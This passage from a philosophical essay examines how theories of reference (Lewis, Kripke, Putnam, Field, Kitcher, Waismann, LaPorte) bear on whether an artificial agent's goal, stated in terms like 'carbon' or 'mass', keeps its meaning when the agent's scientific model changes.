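Another difficulty is deciding which version of a theory defines its terms. If the latest version always does, the meaning of "electron" has changed with every revision. If the first version does, a historian may know more than a physicist about what "electron" means. Lewis found both positions defensible, though each has drawbacks, and did not choose between them. The choice matters a good deal for an agent, because if the latest version defines the terms, each revision of the agent's chemistry would also slightly revise its goal.

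### Reference by causal contact

Putnam and Saul Kripke argued that a term can refer to something that its users describe wrongly. Kripke imagined that a man called Schmidt had proved the theorem that made Kurt Gödel famous, and that Gödel had stolen it from him. Many people can say nothing about Gödel except that he proved the theorem. Kripke thought that they would still be talking about Gödel when they used his name, although Schmidt would fit their description.

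On the causal theory, someone first attaches a term to a thing, often with a sample at hand, by saying something like "Let's call this sort of yellow metal 'gold'." Other people learn the term from that speaker and pass it on, and their uses refer to the same kind of thing because a causal chain connects them to the sample. The description "yellow" helped the first speaker pick out the metal, but gold could turn out not to be yellow.

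Putnam's Twin Earth is a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers has a different chemical formula, abbreviated XYZ. In 1750 nobody on either planet could have told the two liquids apart or known their formulas. Putnam held that "water" nevertheless referred to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth.

If he was right, reading the machine's code could never be enough to determine its goal. Two machines with the same code and beliefs would have different goals if one had learned "carbon" from our charcoal and the other from a lookalike substance on another planet. Both goals would survive the discovery of nuclei, and each machine would learn from it what its goal had been about all along.

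The theory makes it too easy for a term to refer, which is the opposite of the fault in description theories. If chemists had introduced "phlogiston" for whatever causes combustion, it would have referred to oxygen. If "soul" began as a name for whatever makes people think and feel, Tegmark's machine could conclude that souls are brains, though it would still have to work out how to get them to heaven. Hao argues that Putnam did not hold such a permissive view. Putnam wanted to give past speakers the benefit of the doubt only when they would accept a reasonable correction of their description. He thought this applied to Niels Bohr's early use of "electron" but not to "phlogiston". He gave no test for whether a correction is reasonable.

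A further difficulty, which philosophers call the qua problem, is that a sample belongs to many kinds at once. An animal belongs to a subspecies, a species and a genus, and pointing at it does not indicate which of these the speaker means. Similarly, a lump of diamond is a sample of diamond, carbon and crystal, and also of carbon-12 with a slight impurity. Sankey concludes that the speaker needs a description after all, at least one that specifies what category the word is for.

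Kyle Stanford and Philip Kitcher try to narrow this down with a more elaborate causal theory, summarised in Brigandt's *Reference Determination and Conceptual Change* (2005). In their theory, speakers associate a term with a set of samples, a set of foils (things that do not belong to the kind) and a list of typical properties. The term refers to anything with the inner constitution that no foil has and that helps cause every listed property in every sample.

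Suppose the machine's samples are charcoal and diamond, and silicon is a foil. One listed property is that the samples burn to form a gas that clouds limewater, which they do because of their atoms' six protons and the electrons those protons hold. Another is that 3 grams of a sample yield 11 grams of the gas, which depends on the atoms' weight and therefore also on their neutrons. Only the protons and electrons help cause both properties, so "carbon" refers to all atoms with six protons. If the weight property had been the only one listed, the neutrons would have counted too, and "carbon" might have referred only to carbon-12.

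Brigandt doubts that samples and properties are enough to fix what a term refers to. Biologists call a bat's wing and a human arm homologous because both derive from the forelimb of a common ancestor. Biologists who compare species apply "homologous" only to parts of different species, while those who study how bodies develop also apply it to two vertebrae in one animal, because they want to explain why the same structure forms repeatedly. Brigandt argues that these purposes help fix what each group refers to. On this view, a machine that used "carbon" to predict chemical reactions would have some reason to include every isotope, while one that used it to date old wood would have a reason to separate them. But the machine's final goal of making diamond could not supply the purpose, because the machine would need to know what counts as diamond before it could ask which reading of "carbon"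 best serves that goal.

### Combining descriptions with causes

Stathis Psillos proposed a compromise, causal descriptivism, in which a term refers to x if x causes certain observed phenomena and also fits a description of how it causes them. This handles phlogiston better than a purely causal theory does. Oxygen plays a part in combustion, but not by leaving the burning substance, so "phlogiston" does not refer to it.

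A description that is too detailed fits nothing, while one with too little detail fits almost anything. Nineteenth-century physicists believed that light was carried by a medium they called the luminiferous ether. Psillos took this term to refer to the electromagnetic field, because the field explains some of the same phenomena. Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, thinks this reading is too generous, since James Clerk Maxwell's ether was a mechanical substance with a molecular structure, unlike the field.

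Rivat proposes that a description helps fix what a term refers to only in the part that applies where the theory makes accurate predictions. Ernest Rutherford inferred the atomic nucleus in the early 1910s from the way charged particles bounced off thin metal foil. His experiments supported the claim that each atom has a very small, massive, positively charged centre, but they could not show whether that centre was a single point. Under this proposal, describing the nucleus as a point therefore has no bearing on what "nucleus" refers to. The term also does not refer to individual neutrons inside the nucleus, which his model did not cover.

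Scientists can sometimes estimate this reach before a better theory arrives. Galileo's law says that a falling body accelerates at a constant rate g. Someone who suspected that the law would fail at great heights could write

d²z/dt² = −g(1 + a₁(z/z₀) + a₂(z/z₀)² + …),

where z is the height above the ground and z₀ is an unknown distance at which the law breaks down. Whatever the new physics turns out to be, the extra terms are negligible when z is much smaller than z₀. Newton's theory later supplied the values: z₀ is the radius of the Earth and a₁ is −2. At a height of one kilometre the first correction is about 0.03 per cent.

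The same treatment helps "carbon". Chemical reactions never break an atom's nucleus, so the description can replace "has no parts" with "takes part in reactions as a unit", which is still true. The treatment also seems to favour reading "carbon" as the wider kind that includes all the isotopes, if all the machine's evidence came from reactions too coarse to separate them. In that case, carbon-12 was not a distinct candidate within the reach of its theory.

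According to Rivat, chemists had good evidence that burning involves an exchange of something, and a term such as "principle of combustion" could have referred to the agent of this exchange if they had left its direction open. "Phlogiston" failed to refer because chemists also described it as a substance released in burning, and they had not tested enough reactions to know that.

Hao objects that Rivat's method needs a theory that is accurate somewhere. Joseph Priestley isolated oxygen while holding a theory that was wrong throughout, yet Hao thinks he still referred to oxygen when he called the gas in his jar "dephlogisticated air". The remedy is to add instructions to the description. Physicists in the early 1900s knew how to build a cloud chamber, a device in which charged particles leave visible trails, and a chamber built to their instructions still detects electrons. Its resolution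 is far too coarse to reveal quantum effects, so electrons in it do appear to have definite positions and momenta, whereas phlogiston does not leave a metal under any conditions.

The instructions fix the referent without becoming part of the term's meaning. Even if the first cloud chambers were all in the northern hemisphere, "electron" still covers electrons in the south. A machine could fix the referent of "carbon" by a procedure, such as heating wood in a closed vessel and keeping the black solid. The procedure works just as well after nuclei are discovered. Following it in one laboratory would not limit the machine's goal to that laboratory's carbon.

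### When words change in groups

Lewis defined all the new terms of a theory together, but the causal and hybrid theories treat each term separately. Kuhn, in *Dubbing and Redubbing*, argues that this is often impossible because scientists learn certain terms together and have to redefine them together. For example, Aristotle's followers thought that a spinning top moves without a force and a thrown stone moves under one. For Newton, both motions involve forces, and only motion in a straight line at constant speed does not. Scientists could not adopt Newton's "force" without also changing what they meant by "weight".

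Kuhn makes a similar point about water. In 1750 chemists classified substances largely by whether they were solid, liquid or gas, and being liquid was essential to water. After the chemical revolution of the 1780s, they counted ice, water and steam as a single substance. "H₂O" therefore covers more than the old word "water" did, contrary to Putnam's account. Kuhn also thinks Putnam's Twin Earth example is misleading. In the example, a compound with a long chemical formula takes the place of water. He argues that such a compound would be too heavy to evaporate at ordinary temperatures, so visitors who found it in the rivers should report that something is badly wrong with chemistry.

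If Kuhn is right, the machine cannot find "carbon" in its new model without also revising "element", "atom" and "bond". Whether carbon-14 counts as carbon may depend on what it decides about "element". Kuhn similarly asks whether deuterium, the heavy isotope of hydrogen, is hydrogen. How the machine learned its vocabulary could also matter. One physics student may learn Newton's second law as part of what the words mean and the law of gravity as a discovery, and another may learn them the other way round. The students agree until an observation conflicts with the theory, and then they differ over which law they are free to change. Two machines could likewise behave the same way for years and then revise "carbon" differently.

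The usual reply is that rival theories can share referents even when their terms can't be translated into each other. Sankey accepts that the language of the oxygen theory has no equivalent for "phlogiston", because the descriptions that fix the word's reference can't be used in that language. Yet followers of the two theories can point to the same piece of metal and see, without a translation, that they disagree about whether it gains or loses something when heated.

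This reply helps with goals, because a utility function must specify which things count but doesn't require a synonym for the old word. Kuhn himself grants that modern chemistry can pick out what people called "water" in 1750, as H₂O whose particles are packed closely together and moving rapidly. A machine with the goal of filling a reservoir with water in the old sense could therefore keep that goal by using the longer description. The goal would become unclear only in unusual cases, such as at the critical point, where liquid and gas are indistinguishable.

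### Can a theory of reference settle the matter?

People on either side of the dispute about goals could adopt whichever theory of reference suits them, since a strict description theory leaves "carbon" without a referent and a causal theory preserves its referent. Bishop and Stich (1998), in *The Flight to Reference*, object to settling disputes this way. Their main example concerns whether beliefs exist. Some philosophers say that our everyday theory of the mind is badly wrong, that "belief" therefore refers to nothing, and that there are no beliefs. William Lycan accepted that the everyday theory might be badly wrong, but he used a causal theory to argue that "belief" still refers to some inner state and that beliefs therefore exist.

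Both arguments depend on a principle such as "something is a belief if and only if 'belief' refers to it". Bishop and Stich agree that real reference must satisfy this principle. But the rival theories of reference describe different relations between words and things. At most one of those relations can satisfy the principle, and neither side has shown that its own does.

The objection is right about existence. Whether there are atoms with six protons is a question for physics, and no theory of reference bears on it. But even after physics has answered that question, the machine still has to determine which of the things that exist its goal was about.

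Mallon and colleagues attack the evidence for theories of reference, which comes mostly from intuitions about imaginary cases like Kripke's. In two studies with four such stories, researchers asked American and Hong Kong students whom a speaker was talking about when using the name "Gödel". Most Americans chose the man who stole the theorem, as Kripke would, while most of the Hong Kong students chose the man who proved it. But as many as 45 per cent of the Americans chose the man who proved it in one story, and over 30 per cent of the Hong Kong students chose the man who stole it in some. If intuitions determined how words refer, two people who spoke the same language could use "belief" to refer in different ways without knowing it.

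Ichikawa, Maitra and Weatherson (*In Defense of a Kripkean Dogma*) reply that the Gödel story is only a small part of the case for the causal theory, and that deciding between the theories requires quite different data. Machery, Mallon and colleagues answer that most of these criticisms miss their point. The studies are weak evidence about "carbon" because they concern people's names, and Mallon and colleagues call for tests on words for natural kinds. *The Explication Defence of Arguments from Reference* proposes another way to justify a theory of reference, Carnap's method of explication, which replaces a rough concept with a more precise one that serves some purpose. A goal's content would then depend partly on the interpreter's purpose.

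The choice of a theory of reference doesn't always matter. Any theory lenient enough to let "electron" refer will probably let "carbon" refer too, and any theory strict enough to make "phlogiston" empty will probably make "soul" empty too. The theories differ more on whether "carbon" includes carbon-14.

### An agent on its own

Scientists use their terms within a community, and an artificial agent may not belong to one. On the causal theory, as Mallon and colleagues state it, reference begins when someone introduces a term into a linguistic community. Communities also let people use words they only half understand. Kuhn observes that someone who knows no chemistry can say that water is H₂O because there are experts who do know it, but a machine working alone has no experts to rely on.

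An agent might instead rely on its own past. On Kitcher's theory, as Bishop and Stich report it, a speaker can borrow a word's reference from her "own earlier self", so one agent could in principle form the whole chain. But Kitcher's speaker intends to go on using the word as before. A program that copies the label "type 6" from one model to the next may have no such intention, and copying the label is not enough to preserve its reference. Hao points out that Wolfgang Pauli and James Chadwick both used the word "neutron" in the early 1930s, but for different particles. Pauli's is now called the neutrino.

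The designers could be the missing community. If the machine took "carbon" from them and treated their usage as authoritative, its term would refer to whatever theirs did. But the type-6 machine received only a number and some rules for using it, and it is doubtful whether that amounts to borrowing a word. How the machine acquired its vocabulary would not matter to Kuhn. He says a surgeon could implant a vocabulary with the same results, but he thinks the surgeon would also have to implant memory traces of the examples.

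A community can also correct its members. If a chemist had started calling oxygen "phlogiston", colleagues would have objected. When a lone machine matches an old term to a new model, nobody else uses the term, so nobody can object. Putnam's benefit of the doubt offers little help here, because it relies on the corrections a speaker would accept, and a machine's update procedure determines which corrections it would accept. If acceptance were all that mattered, no machine could ever be wrong about its own goal, even if its procedure matched "carbon" to lead. Only something independent of the procedure, such as the old description or the original samples, could make that match a mistake.

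The samples may therefore matter more for a lone agent than for a scientist. When Murray Gell-Mann proposed quarks in 1964, no experiment had detected any. Hao thinks that "quark" could then refer only to something that fitted his description exactly, and that its reference became more secure when experimenters made contact with the particles. A machine that knows carbon only from a table of rules is in the position Gell-Mann was in, and a small error in the table could leave its term with no referent. If another machine with the same code had spent years burning charcoal and weighing the gas, its term could keep its referent despite the same error, because the term would be attached to the charcoal.

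## When one old term fits two new quantities

Samples can tie a term to the world, but they cannot separate two quantities that have the same value in every sample. Physicists before Einstein were in this position with the word "mass". They weighed bodies, used the results to predict how the bodies would move, and assumed they were dealing with a single quantity. Special relativity contains two quantities that each fit part of what these physicists believed. The philosopher Hartry Field argued in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973) that no fact made the older word refer to one of these quantities rather than the other.

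The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Equivalence of Mass and Energy* defines both. The relativistic mass of a body is the mass that an observer measures while moving at a constant velocity relative to it. If the observer and the body are at rest relative to each other, the measurement gives the body's rest mass, which physicists also call proper mass. For a body with rest mass m and speed v,

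relativistic mass = γm, where γ = 1/√(1 − v²/c²)

and c is the speed of light. The factor γ equals 1 for a body at rest and grows without limit as the speed approaches c. Observers who move differently have different frames of reference. They disagree about a body's relativistic mass and agree about its rest mass.

Newtonian physicists believed that momentum equals mass times velocity and that a body has the same mass in every frame. According to relativity, no quantity satisfies both beliefs. Momentum is γmv, where m is rest mass, so the first belief is true of relativistic mass (γm), which differs between frames. Rest mass is the same in every frame, but multiplying it by velocity doesn't give the momentum.

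Ryan (2002), in *Feyerabend and incommensurability*, describes the next step in Field's argument. Newton could have referred to either quantity despite having a false belief about it. We could say he meant relativistic mass and wrongly believed that it is the same in every frame, or that he meant rest mass and wrongly believed that momentum is rest mass times velocity. Field saw no basis for preferring one account to the other, and concluded that there was no fact about which quantity Newton meant.

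### Partial reference

A Newtonian who put an object on an accurate balance and said that its mass was between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms was surely right. This counts against the view, implied by a strict description theory, that the old word referred to nothing. Field wanted to explain how the Newtonian's statement could be true even though "mass" had no definite referent.

He proposed that "mass" partially referred to rest mass and partially to relativistic mass, and fully referred to neither. To evaluate a sentence, we interpret the word first as one candidate and then as the other. The sentence is true if it is true under both interpretations, false if it is false under both, and otherwise has no definite truth value.

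| Newtonian statement | If "mass" is rest mass | If "mass" is relativistic mass | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| This object, at rest on the balance, has a mass between 1.21 and 1.22 kg | True | True | True |
| A body with more mass needs more force for the same change of velocity | True | True | True |
| Momentum is mass times velocity | False | True | Indefinite |
| Mass is the same in every frame | True | False | Indefinite |
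| Momentum is mass times velocity, and mass is the same in every frame | False | False | False |

The last row is the surprising one because it joins two indefinite statements into one that is plainly false. This seems the right verdict on Newtonian physics, which was wrong as a whole although much of what Newtonians said was true.

Field distinguished partial reference from ambiguity. He thought physicists today use "mass" ambiguously, for one quantity or the other, whereas each of Newton's uses partially referred to both. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (1998) calls Field's claim less sweeping than Quine's view that there is never a fact about what any part of a sentence refers to.

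Field added that many current scientific terms are probably indeterminate too. David Papineau objected that this undermines the verdicts of "true" in the table, and Ryan agrees. If future physicists divide rest mass into two quantities, a sentence that is true on both current candidates might be false on one of the new ones. The objection is stronger against exact laws than against weighings. For the object on the balance, the values of both successors to rest mass would presumably have to lie between 1.21 and 1.22 kilograms, or the new theory would conflict with the measurement.

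Cases like "mass" may be uncommon. Papineau (1996), in *Theory-Dependent Terms*, argues that definitions of theoretical terms are always somewhat imprecise but that this doesn't normally make their reference indeterminate. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, offers an explanation. A term can keep its referent despite large errors in a theory if its possible referents are few and far apart. If a bag of 5-gram coins weighs 51 grams, for example, we conclude that it holds ten coins, because it can't hold 10.2. Norton thinks that "mass" would keep its referent for this reason. But having few candidates doesn't help when two of them are equally close, and Field's case is more like a bag that weighs 52.5 grams, midway between the weights of ten and eleven coins.

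### Did "mass" always mean rest mass?

John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field in 1977 that there was strong evidence that the Newtonian term referred to rest mass. They also denied that the modern word is ambiguous, arguing that it too refers only to rest mass. They accepted that partial reference was possible in principle but rejected this example of it.

Rivadulla (2004), in *The Newtonian Limit of Relativity Theory and the Rationality of Theory Change*, defends their conclusion with physics. In relativity, a body's energy E and momentum p both depend on the frame, but the combination

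m = √(E²/c² − p²)/c

is the same in all frames. Rivadulla holds that this is the only mass there is. The factor γ belongs to the formula for momentum, and physicists created a second "mass" by attaching γ to m instead. Einstein himself advised against speaking of the mass of a moving body in a letter of 1948, and preferred to use only rest mass. Rivadulla thinks that Field found an indeterminacy because he was misled by a superfluous concept.

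This is a good reason for physicists to stop using relativistic mass, but it is weaker evidence about what Newton meant. The quantity γm exists whether or not textbooks name it, and a preference that physicists formed after 1905 can't have influenced what anyone meant in 1700. Better evidence is that Newtonians regarded mass as something a body has in itself, which is true of rest mass but not of relativistic mass, which depends on the reference frame.

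But Newtonians also held that the total mass of an isolated group of bodies never changes. Suppose two lumps of putty, each with a rest mass of 1 kilogram, collide head-on at speeds for which γ is 1.2, stick together and come to rest. Their energy of motion becomes heat, which counts towards the rest mass of the combined lump. The sum of the rest masses therefore rises from 2 kilograms to 2.4, while the sum of the relativistic masses stays at 2.4. So the belief in conservation favours relativistic mass.

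The belief that force equals mass times acceleration fits neither candidate. The ratio of force to acceleration is γ³m for a push along the direction of motion and γm for a sideways push, which is why physicists once spoke of "longitudinal" and "transverse" mass. Earman and Fine may still be right, because the idea that mass is intrinsic could matter more than any equation. But that is a judgement about which Newtonian beliefs were most important, and Newtonians never had a reason to rank them.

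Their reply works for an artificial agent only if something in the agent supplies the ranking. Suppose a machine learns Newtonian physics and stores one number for each body under the symbol "mass". It never changes this number when the body speeds up, which suggests rest mass. It also multiplies the number by velocity to calculate momentum, which suggests relativistic mass. Nothing in the program indicates which of these instructions the machine should give up if they conflict. If its designers had marked one as a definition and the other as a revisable hypothesis, there would be a stronger case that the symbol has a single referent.

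In 1980 Robert Nola, whose work Hao builds on, reached a conclusion similar to Earman and Fine's by a different argument. He used the causal theory of Kripke and Putnam to argue that "mass" kept the same referent from Newton to Einstein, even though the theory of motion changed. If causal contact with a quantity fixes the referent, there is no need to rank the beliefs.

When Newtonians weighed a body at rest, they were in contact with both its rest mass and its relativistic mass, which are equal at rest. This is like the problem of the diamond, which is a sample of both carbon and crystal, except that here no new sample at rest could separate the two quantities. Even at 300 metres per second, about the speed of an airliner, a body's relativistic mass exceeds its rest mass by only 5 parts in 10 trillion.

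An agent would therefore need experience with very fast bodies. A machine that had worked with a particle accelerator, and had always calculated mass by dividing momentum by velocity, would have stored values of γm. Its symbol would be more strongly connected to relativistic mass than Newton's word was. Nola's reply would leave the symbol as unsettled as before if the machine had only ever weighed things on a bench.

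### Different uses with different referents

Kitcher thought that a word could have several referents over time without any single use of it being indeterminate. *Genes* (Kitcher 1982) restates this theory, which he first published in 1978. In this theory, every use of a word goes back to an initiating event, in which somebody either was in contact with a thing or intended to refer to whatever fitted a description. A word's "reference potential" is the set of such events that its users accept. To find the referent of a particular use, a historian looks for the intention that best explains why the speaker said it. Scientists usually intend to refer to what their colleagues refer to, to a natural kind, and to something they can specify. When these intentions conflict, a scientist may follow different ones on different occasions.

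Kitcher illustrated the idea with a story, which Ryan retells, about a millionairess called Eustacia Evergreen who hires an impersonator to avoid publicity. The impersonator moves into a new neighbourhood under her name. A neighbour promises to introduce a friend to Eustacia Evergreen. Kitcher thinks the name here refers to the millionairess, because the neighbour mainly wants the friend to meet a celebrity. When the neighbour says that Eustacia Evergreen invited everyone to a party yesterday, the name refers to the impersonator.

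Kitcher's scientific example is Priestley's "dephlogisticated air", which Le Moyne College's *Elements and Atoms* identifies as oxygen. Kitcher accepted that identification for only some of Priestley's uses. When Priestley described a gas he had collected, the initiating event was his contact with oxygen, so he referred to oxygen. When he meant whatever is left of air once its phlogiston is removed, he relied on a description that nothing fits, so he referred to nothing. Translating the term as "oxygen" every time would make some of Priestley's false statements true.

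The method requires a way to tell the uses apart, which isn't always available. The sentence "dephlogisticated air supports burning because it contains no phlogiston" seems to rely on both the gas in the jar and the false description. "Mass" raises the same problem. On Kitcher's approach, Newton could have referred to relativistic mass when he discussed momentum and to rest mass when he discussed frames, which would make both statements true. But a Newtonian who used both in one calculation would then have switched quantities halfway through, and there is no sign that any Newtonian intended to. According to Ryan, Kitcher said in 1978 that he had found no convincing case in the history of science that required partial reference, though he and Kyle Stanford offered one in 2000.

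Kitcher's reply is hardest to apply to an agent that stores its goal in a single symbol. Newton wrote "mass" on many occasions with different intentions, but the machine's utility function contains the symbol once, and the program reads it the same way every time it scores an outcome. The symbol may also appear in the code for weighing bodies and in the code for calculating momentum, and Kitcher could assign those uses different referents. That would still leave open what the symbol refers to in the utility function. It would need its own initiating event there, such as a designer typing it in with a particular quantity in mind. If the designer was also a Newtonian, Field's problem arises again.

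### A machine that maximizes mass

Suppose the bench machine's goal is to maximize the mass of a single block, as measured from its laboratory. (With several blocks, it would also have to decide whether to add up their separate rest masses, which the putty shows is not a trivial matter.) The machine then adopts special relativity. It can have either a block of 10 kilograms at rest or a block with a rest mass of 9 kilograms moving at a speed for which γ is 1.2. That speed is

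v = c√(1 − 1/1.2²) ≈ 0.55c,

a little over half the speed of light. The moving block has a relativistic mass of 1.2 × 9 = 10.8 kilograms. If "mass" means rest mass, the machine should choose the block at rest, and if it means relativistic mass, it should choose the moving one. Field's rule gives no verdict, because "the moving block has more mass" is true on one candidate and false on the other.

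Many other choices have a definite answer:

| Alternative to a 10 kg block at rest | Its rest mass | Its relativistic mass | Which block has more mass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 kg block at 300 m/s | 9 kg | 9.0000000000045 kg | The block at rest, on both readings |
| 9 kg block at 0.55c | 9 kg | 10.8 kg | The readings disagree |
| 11 kg block at 0.55c | 11 kg | 13.2 kg | The moving block, on both readings |

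The readings disagree only when the moving block's rest mass is below 10 kilograms and its relativistic mass is above 10. At 0.55c, this happens for every rest mass between about 8.3 and 10 kilograms. At 300 metres per second, it happens only if the rest mass is less than 5 billionths of a gram short of 10 kilograms. So the goal is determinate for nearly every choice that could arise on a laboratory bench, but indeterminate for a wide range of choices at high speed.

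The goal has a second gap, because relativistic mass depends on the observer's frame. The Newtonian machine had no reason to record whose measurements counted, since it believed that all observers would get the same result. The phrase "as measured from the laboratory" was added above to make the example work. If the goal were about relativistic mass as measured by the machine, the machine could increase the block's mass just by flying away from it at great speed.

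How much this ambiguity matters depends on what the machine can do. Energy spent on accelerating a block adds at most E/c² to its relativistic mass, so a kilowatt-hour adds at most about 40 billionths of a gram. On either reading, a machine with an ordinary electricity supply would ignore this gain and look for a heavier block, so an observer couldn't tell which reading it was following. Bringing the 9-kilogram block up to 0.55c takes at least 1.6 × 10¹⁷ joules, about the energy of a 39-megaton bomb. A machine with that much energy available would behave very differently on the two readings. If "mass" meant rest mass, accelerating the block would be a waste, and the machine would do better to add matter to it. If "mass" meant relativistic mass, the machine would have a reason to build an accelerator and keep increasing the block's speed, because relativistic mass grows without limit as speed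 approaches that of light.

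## Gaps in a goal's meaning before anything changes

If Field was right about "mass", the word already lacked a single referent in 1700, and relativity only exposed this. The same may be true of goals. Carbon-14 forms naturally in the upper atmosphere, so a chemist collecting carbon in 1850 was already handling a few carbon-14 atoms. If nothing settled whether the chemist's goal covered those atoms, the goal already had a gap, which the discovery of isotopes later exposed.

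An agent could not find such a gap by inspecting its own model. The type-6 machine's utility function gives a number to every state in the old model, and none of those states specifies neutrons. But a single old state, such as "a diamond of 100 carbon atoms", describes many real situations, and some of them include carbon-14. The gap concerns which of these situations the goal was about.

### Open texture

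The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this kind of gap "open texture" in "Verifiability" (1945), which argues against the idea that observation can conclusively verify a statement. Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, quote his main examples. Someone says that there is a cat next door, goes to look, strokes the animal and hears it purr. Later it grows to a gigantic size, or comes back to life after dying. Past use of the word "cat" doesn't determine whether the animal is a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species. Waismann also imagined a substance that looked like gold and passed every chemical test for gold but gave off a new sort of radiation. Zeifert, in *Rethinking Hart*, lists a third example, a friend who disappears.

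Shapiro and Roberts give a more exact definition, on which a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any fact about the world determines whether the word applies.

Waismann distinguished open texture from vagueness. "Heap" and "pink" are vague because people's everyday use of them wavers, while "gold" may cause no trouble in practice and still have open texture. A more exact rule can reduce vagueness, for example by counting a man as tall if his height is at least 1.835 metres, but no rule removes open texture, because nobody knows in advance where the next doubt will come from. Ambiguity differs from both, since an ambiguous word already has two meanings. The philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of open texture is "mother", which had one meaning and few doubtful cases until medicine allowed one woman to provide the egg and another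 to carry the child. People can fill this gap by coining "gestational mother" or by letting "mother" become ambiguous.

The line between open texture and vagueness isn't perfectly sharp. Ogleznev (2022) notes in *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument and Definability of Empirical Concepts* that Waismann described open texture as something like the "possibility of vagueness". *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that he also failed to separate questions about meaning from questions about knowledge. We don't know whether the animal next door will ever grow to a gigantic size, but that is only a gap in our knowledge. Whether an animal that did so would be a cat is a question about meaning, and only gaps in meaning could make a goal indeterminate.

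Many of these cases arise when speakers' assumptions turn out to be false. Shapiro and Roberts point out that people assume cats stay roughly the same size. Nineteenth-century chemists assumed that all atoms of an element have the same weight. Ogleznev argues that open texture is part of a concept's nature and does not come only from unforeseen events. This supports the view that a new model exposes gaps that were already there. It also means that a designer could not prevent them by writing a longer definition, because the words in the definition would have open texture too.

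### An aeroplane on an isolated island

In "Predicate Meets Property" (1982), the philosopher Mark Wilson described a case in which how people fill a gap in a word's meaning depends on chance. The people of an isolated island have never seen an aeroplane. When one flies over, they call it a great silver bird, and from then on they count aeroplanes as birds. In another version, the plane crashes unseen in the jungle, and the islanders find it months later with its crew camped around the wreck. They call it a great silver house, and would not call it a bird even after learning that it had flown. In both versions, the islanders think they are using "bird" as they always have.

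In both versions, the islanders had the same history, beliefs and vocabulary until the plane arrived. If they use the word "bird" correctly in both, their earlier use of it cannot have settled whether aeroplanes were birds.

A supporter of the causal theory of reference could reply that the first group made a mistake, because their word got its reference from gulls and sparrows and an aeroplane is not that kind of thing. They would find this out if they took one apart. The reply works if "bird" was a word for a biological kind. But it may have been a word for large and small things that fly, and the islanders had never had to choose between the two meanings. Shapiro and Roberts raise the same difficulty about natural-kind terms in general, which many philosophers exempt from open texture because they think science will discover the terms' exact boundaries. Shapiro and Roberts ask what makes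 a term a natural-kind term, and whose intentions count.

Two copies of the type-6 machine could differ in the same way. Suppose one copy first detects carbon-14 as a trace ingredient of charcoal. It finds that these atoms bond like the others and keeps storing them as type 6. The other copy first detects carbon-14 in a tank of nitrogen near a nuclear reactor. Neutrons turn some of the nitrogen into carbon-14, which slowly decays back into nitrogen, so this copy stores the new atoms under a new number, as an unstable relative of nitrogen. Later both copies learn all of nuclear physics, and each keeps its own classification. Neither machine's records would show its goal changing. So a smooth update is poor evidence that the old goal already had the new goal's content.

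### Jade and heavy water

LaPorte (2004), in *Natural Kinds and Conceptual Change*, argues that real scientists regularly fill gaps in the way Wilson's imaginary islanders do. He thinks that conclusions such as "whales are not fish" and "water is H₂O" are largely stipulations that refine what the words mean. The usual view is that scientists discovered these facts and that "fish" and "water" kept their meanings throughout. LaPorte accepts the causal theory and, like Sankey, answers the qua problem by letting the speaker specify what category the word is for. But investigation often turns up several kinds that fit both the samples and the description, and scientists then choose among them.

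LaPorte's best-known example is jade. For thousands of years, Chinese carvers worked a stone now called nephrite. In the eighteenth century a different mineral, jadeite, began to arrive from Burma. By his account, Chinese speakers could tell the two apart but came to count both as jade. If the old samples had already fixed the word's meaning as nephrite alone, jadeite would not have been true jade. LaPorte thinks speakers would have made no error whether they included jadeite or excluded it.

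Ian Hacking disputed this history in "The Contingencies of Ambiguity" (2007), and the record does look complicated. *Chinese Jade • Guangzhou Jade Market Puzzle* (Hughes, Leelawatanasuk and colleagues, 2012), which draws on Hacking's article, reports that the Chinese gave the vivid green Burmese stone its own name, *feicui*, after the kingfisher. Lotus Gemology's *From Baoshi to Fei Cui* (2026) dates the first use of that name for Burmese jade to 1719. The archaeologist Gina Barnes says commercial imports began only after 1784. So the Chinese had a separate word for the new stone before most of it arrived.

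The English word "jade" comes from a Spanish phrase for a stone that people in Mesoamerica used against pains in the side. That stone was jadeite. By the mid-seventeenth century the American supply had ended. Europeans forgot the stone and gave its name to carvings from China, as the American Museum of Natural History's *"Jade" By Any Other Name* recounts. Those carvings were nephrite. In 1863 the French chemist Alexis Damour analysed green objects that had reached Europe after British and French troops looted the Summer Palace in Beijing. He found they were chemically different from nephrite and named their mineral jadeite.

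This is awkward for LaPorte, because nobody in the story seems to have decided what jade was. But it doesn't support the view that people discovered what the word had meant all along. If the first samples had fixed the reference of the English word, Chinese nephrite would never have been jade. According to a review of LaPorte's book in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, experts now treat jade as two natural kinds, while the public uses the word as before.

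LaPorte's other main example is heavy water, in which the hydrogen is deuterium, an isotope with an extra neutron. Heavy water freezes at nearly 4°C and is poisonous to mammals in large amounts. LaPorte imagines a planet, Deuterium Earth, with an ocean of heavy water, which the people there call "dwater" and don't regard as a kind of water. He concludes that chemists on Earth refined a vague word when they classified heavy water as water, and that they could have refined it to exclude heavy water instead.

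Massimi (2012), in *Dwatery ocean*, gives two replies to LaPorte. The first is that "dwater" lacks the scientific standing of "heavy water". Chemists classify elements by the number of protons, so deuterium is hydrogen. People also had no natural pool of heavy water to name separately, since only about 150 in every million hydrogen atoms on Earth are deuterium, and making heavy water for reactors takes hundreds of separation stages. The second is that a term for a natural kind must support predictions from examined samples to unexamined ones. Massimi argues that "dwater" can do so only if LaPorte tacitly assumes that chemical composition fixes its reference, the assumption he set out to reject.

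These replies are strong once the periodic table is accepted. But Massimi grants that one could conceivably count isotopic varieties as different substances, and that chemists count them as the same because of how they came to classify elements. LaPorte asks whether anything required chemists to do this before they adopted that classification. Everyday usage probably didn't require it. Tobia, Newman and Knobe asked people about cases like Twin Earth and found that they use two sets of criteria for natural kinds, rather than deep causal properties alone.

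Even so, classification is not arbitrary. According to a review in *Metapsychology*, we could have decided that whales are fish, but not that they are rodents. Similarly, a machine that learned nuclear physics might be free to decide whether "carbon" covers carbon-14, but it could not correctly decide that the word covers lead.

### Did "carbon" already cover carbon-14?

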